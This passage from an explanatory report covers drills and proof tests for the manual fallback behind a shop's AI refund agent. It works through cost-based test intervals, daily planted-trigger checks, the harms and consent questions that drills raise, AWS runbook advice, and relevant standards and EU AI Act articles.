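The shop could switch the agent off for one shift and send refund requests straight to people. At 100,000 requests a month, about 550 would arrive in a four-hour shift. If each takes six minutes, the shop would need 14 people, which may be more than the whole team. It could start with 5% of customers, which one person could handle. That would test whether the team still knows how to settle refunds and might reveal a dependency like the ones on Chubby. It wouldn't show much about how the path handles overload, because a path that copes with 5% of requests may still fail under all of them,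 as Amazon's database did when every cache failed.

**Repeating tests after a model change.** The proof-test formula assumes that faults arrive at unknown times, but the shop knows when it installs a new model and can test that day. AWS's *Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components* advises teams to rerun failure tests after every change in an agent's behaviour, and to block the release if the results get worse. It also recommends tests with late handoffs, damaged case notes and delayed approvals. The refund team's record applies to the new model only if the new tickets resemble the old ones. For example, a model that writes shorter tickets could leave out the parcel's weight.

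Suppliers sometimes change a model without notice, so the shop also needs a small daily test. If the agent normally misses 5% of planted triggers, the shop could run 20 a day in a copy of its systems and investigate whenever the agent misses four or more. This test would have an 89% chance of catching an unannounced update on the first day if the update raised the miss rate to 30%, and would raise a false alarm about once every two months.

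### What drills cost, and whom they can hurt

The cost of a test determines how often it is worth running. Let c be that cost, D the number of triggers a month and L the loss from each failure. Testing every T months costs c/T a month, and hidden faults cost λ × T/2 × D × L. The total is lowest when:

T = √(2c / (λ × D × L))

With 0.02 faults a month, ten triggers a month and a loss of 900 dollars each time the path fails, a 5-dollar dummy ticket is worth sending about once a week. A 100-dollar test is worth running monthly, and a 5,000-dollar drill about every seven and a half months. If each failure cost 90,000 dollars, the shop should run the expensive drill about every three weeks. These intervals are only a starting point, because they assume that each test finds every fault and that nobody notices a fault between tests. The cheap test will usually find fewer kinds of fault.

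Drills can also do damage. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 began with a test of a backup power source for the reactor's coolant pumps, according to O'Reilly's *Minimize Blast Radius*. The same chapter reports that some experiments at Netflix affected more users than planned and needed an emergency stop. Google's DiRT, which involves hundreds of staff for several days, has caused accidental outages and lost revenue.

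Google limits the damage by having a technical team review each test and write a plan for undoing it. A command centre watches all the tests as they run. A team that knows its service would fail can say so in advance and skip the outage, but a team that expects to pass must still take the test. By the same rule, if everyone knows that the refund desk has no cover on Sundays, the shop should arrange cover before it spends money on a Sunday drill.

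Consent is simplest for tagged cases, because no real customer is involved. The refund team should know that some tickets are tests, though not which ones, and managers shouldn't use the results to punish individuals. Random routing does affect real customers, but only in that they get a person instead of an agent and may wait longer. The shop can mention this in its terms. If nobody picks up a case within ten minutes, the shop can return it to the agent and record a failure on the receiving side.

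Injecting a fault into a real customer's chat is harder to justify, because the customer gets worse service for the benefit of others and probably doesn't know it. The shop could run these experiments on its own employees' orders first. It could then invite volunteers, or exclude urgent cases and compensate anyone it delays. In a hospital or an emergency call centre, a delay could kill someone, so those services should inject faults only in a simulation.

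### Guidance for agents

AWS's *Implement break-glass operational runbooks* gives the most specific public advice on drills for agents. Its runbooks are written instructions for doing the agent's work by hand in an emergency. AWS recommends that staff talk through the steps every quarter in a tabletop exercise, and carry them out twice a year in a full drill, in an environment separate from the live service.

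The instructions should state when to switch to manual work, so nobody has to debate it under pressure. AWS's example triggers include an error rate above 50% for 15 minutes and five minutes with no agent service. AWS also warns against keeping the runbook in a system that fails along with the agent, and against procedures that only one or two people know.

This schedule is reasonable for a first programme, but it leaves the path unproven for long periods. At 0.02 hidden faults a month, half-yearly drills give an average unavailability of 6%. If the tabletop exercises find half the faults, the figure falls to 4.5%. The drills also take place outside live service, whereas Gabrielson, writing for the same company, recommends exercising an essential fallback in live service as often as possible. The conditions for switching to manual work wouldn't detect an agent that otherwise works normally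 but misses one trigger in five, so the shop would also need tagged cases.

AWS gives no results from such drills, so Google's exercises are a better guide to what a first attempt might find. Gupta knows of no systematic use of chaos engineering on language model agents before ReliabilityBench. However, ReliabilityBench is a benchmark and involves no live customers or staff.

### Standards and law

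Proof tests are an established requirement for industrial safety equipment. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511, which covers chemical and similar plants, requires operators to set the test frequency by calculating the probability of failure on demand, as quoted in Risknowlogy's *How to decide the proof test frequency?* IEC reissued the whole series in June 2026, according to the catalogue entry for its *Functional safety* (2026), so operators should check the current wording. The parent standard, IEC 61508, is still in its second edition, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third.

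Standards for AI in safety equipment are less settled. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) is a technical report, so it offers guidance but sets no requirements. Among other arrangements, it covers using a safety function without AI to guard equipment that AI controls, much like the hard limit in the shop's payment software. ISO/IEC is preparing a more formal specification with the same title, and the comment period on a draft of its third part, which contains examples, closed in April 2026.

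None of these standards covers a refund desk. The European Union's AI Act has a wider scope, but its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, which probably don't include an ordinary refund agent. For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires a design that lets people override the output and stop the system safely. Article 15 mentions backup plans as one way to make a system robust. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act also requires informed consent, with some exceptions, when a developer tests certain high-risk systems on people in real conditions before market release.

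These articles of the EU AI Act don't require drills or set an interval for them. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. Under the proposal, the duties for uses such as hiring and credit scoring would start in December 2027 at the latest. A company with a high-risk system therefore has to check which date applies to it.
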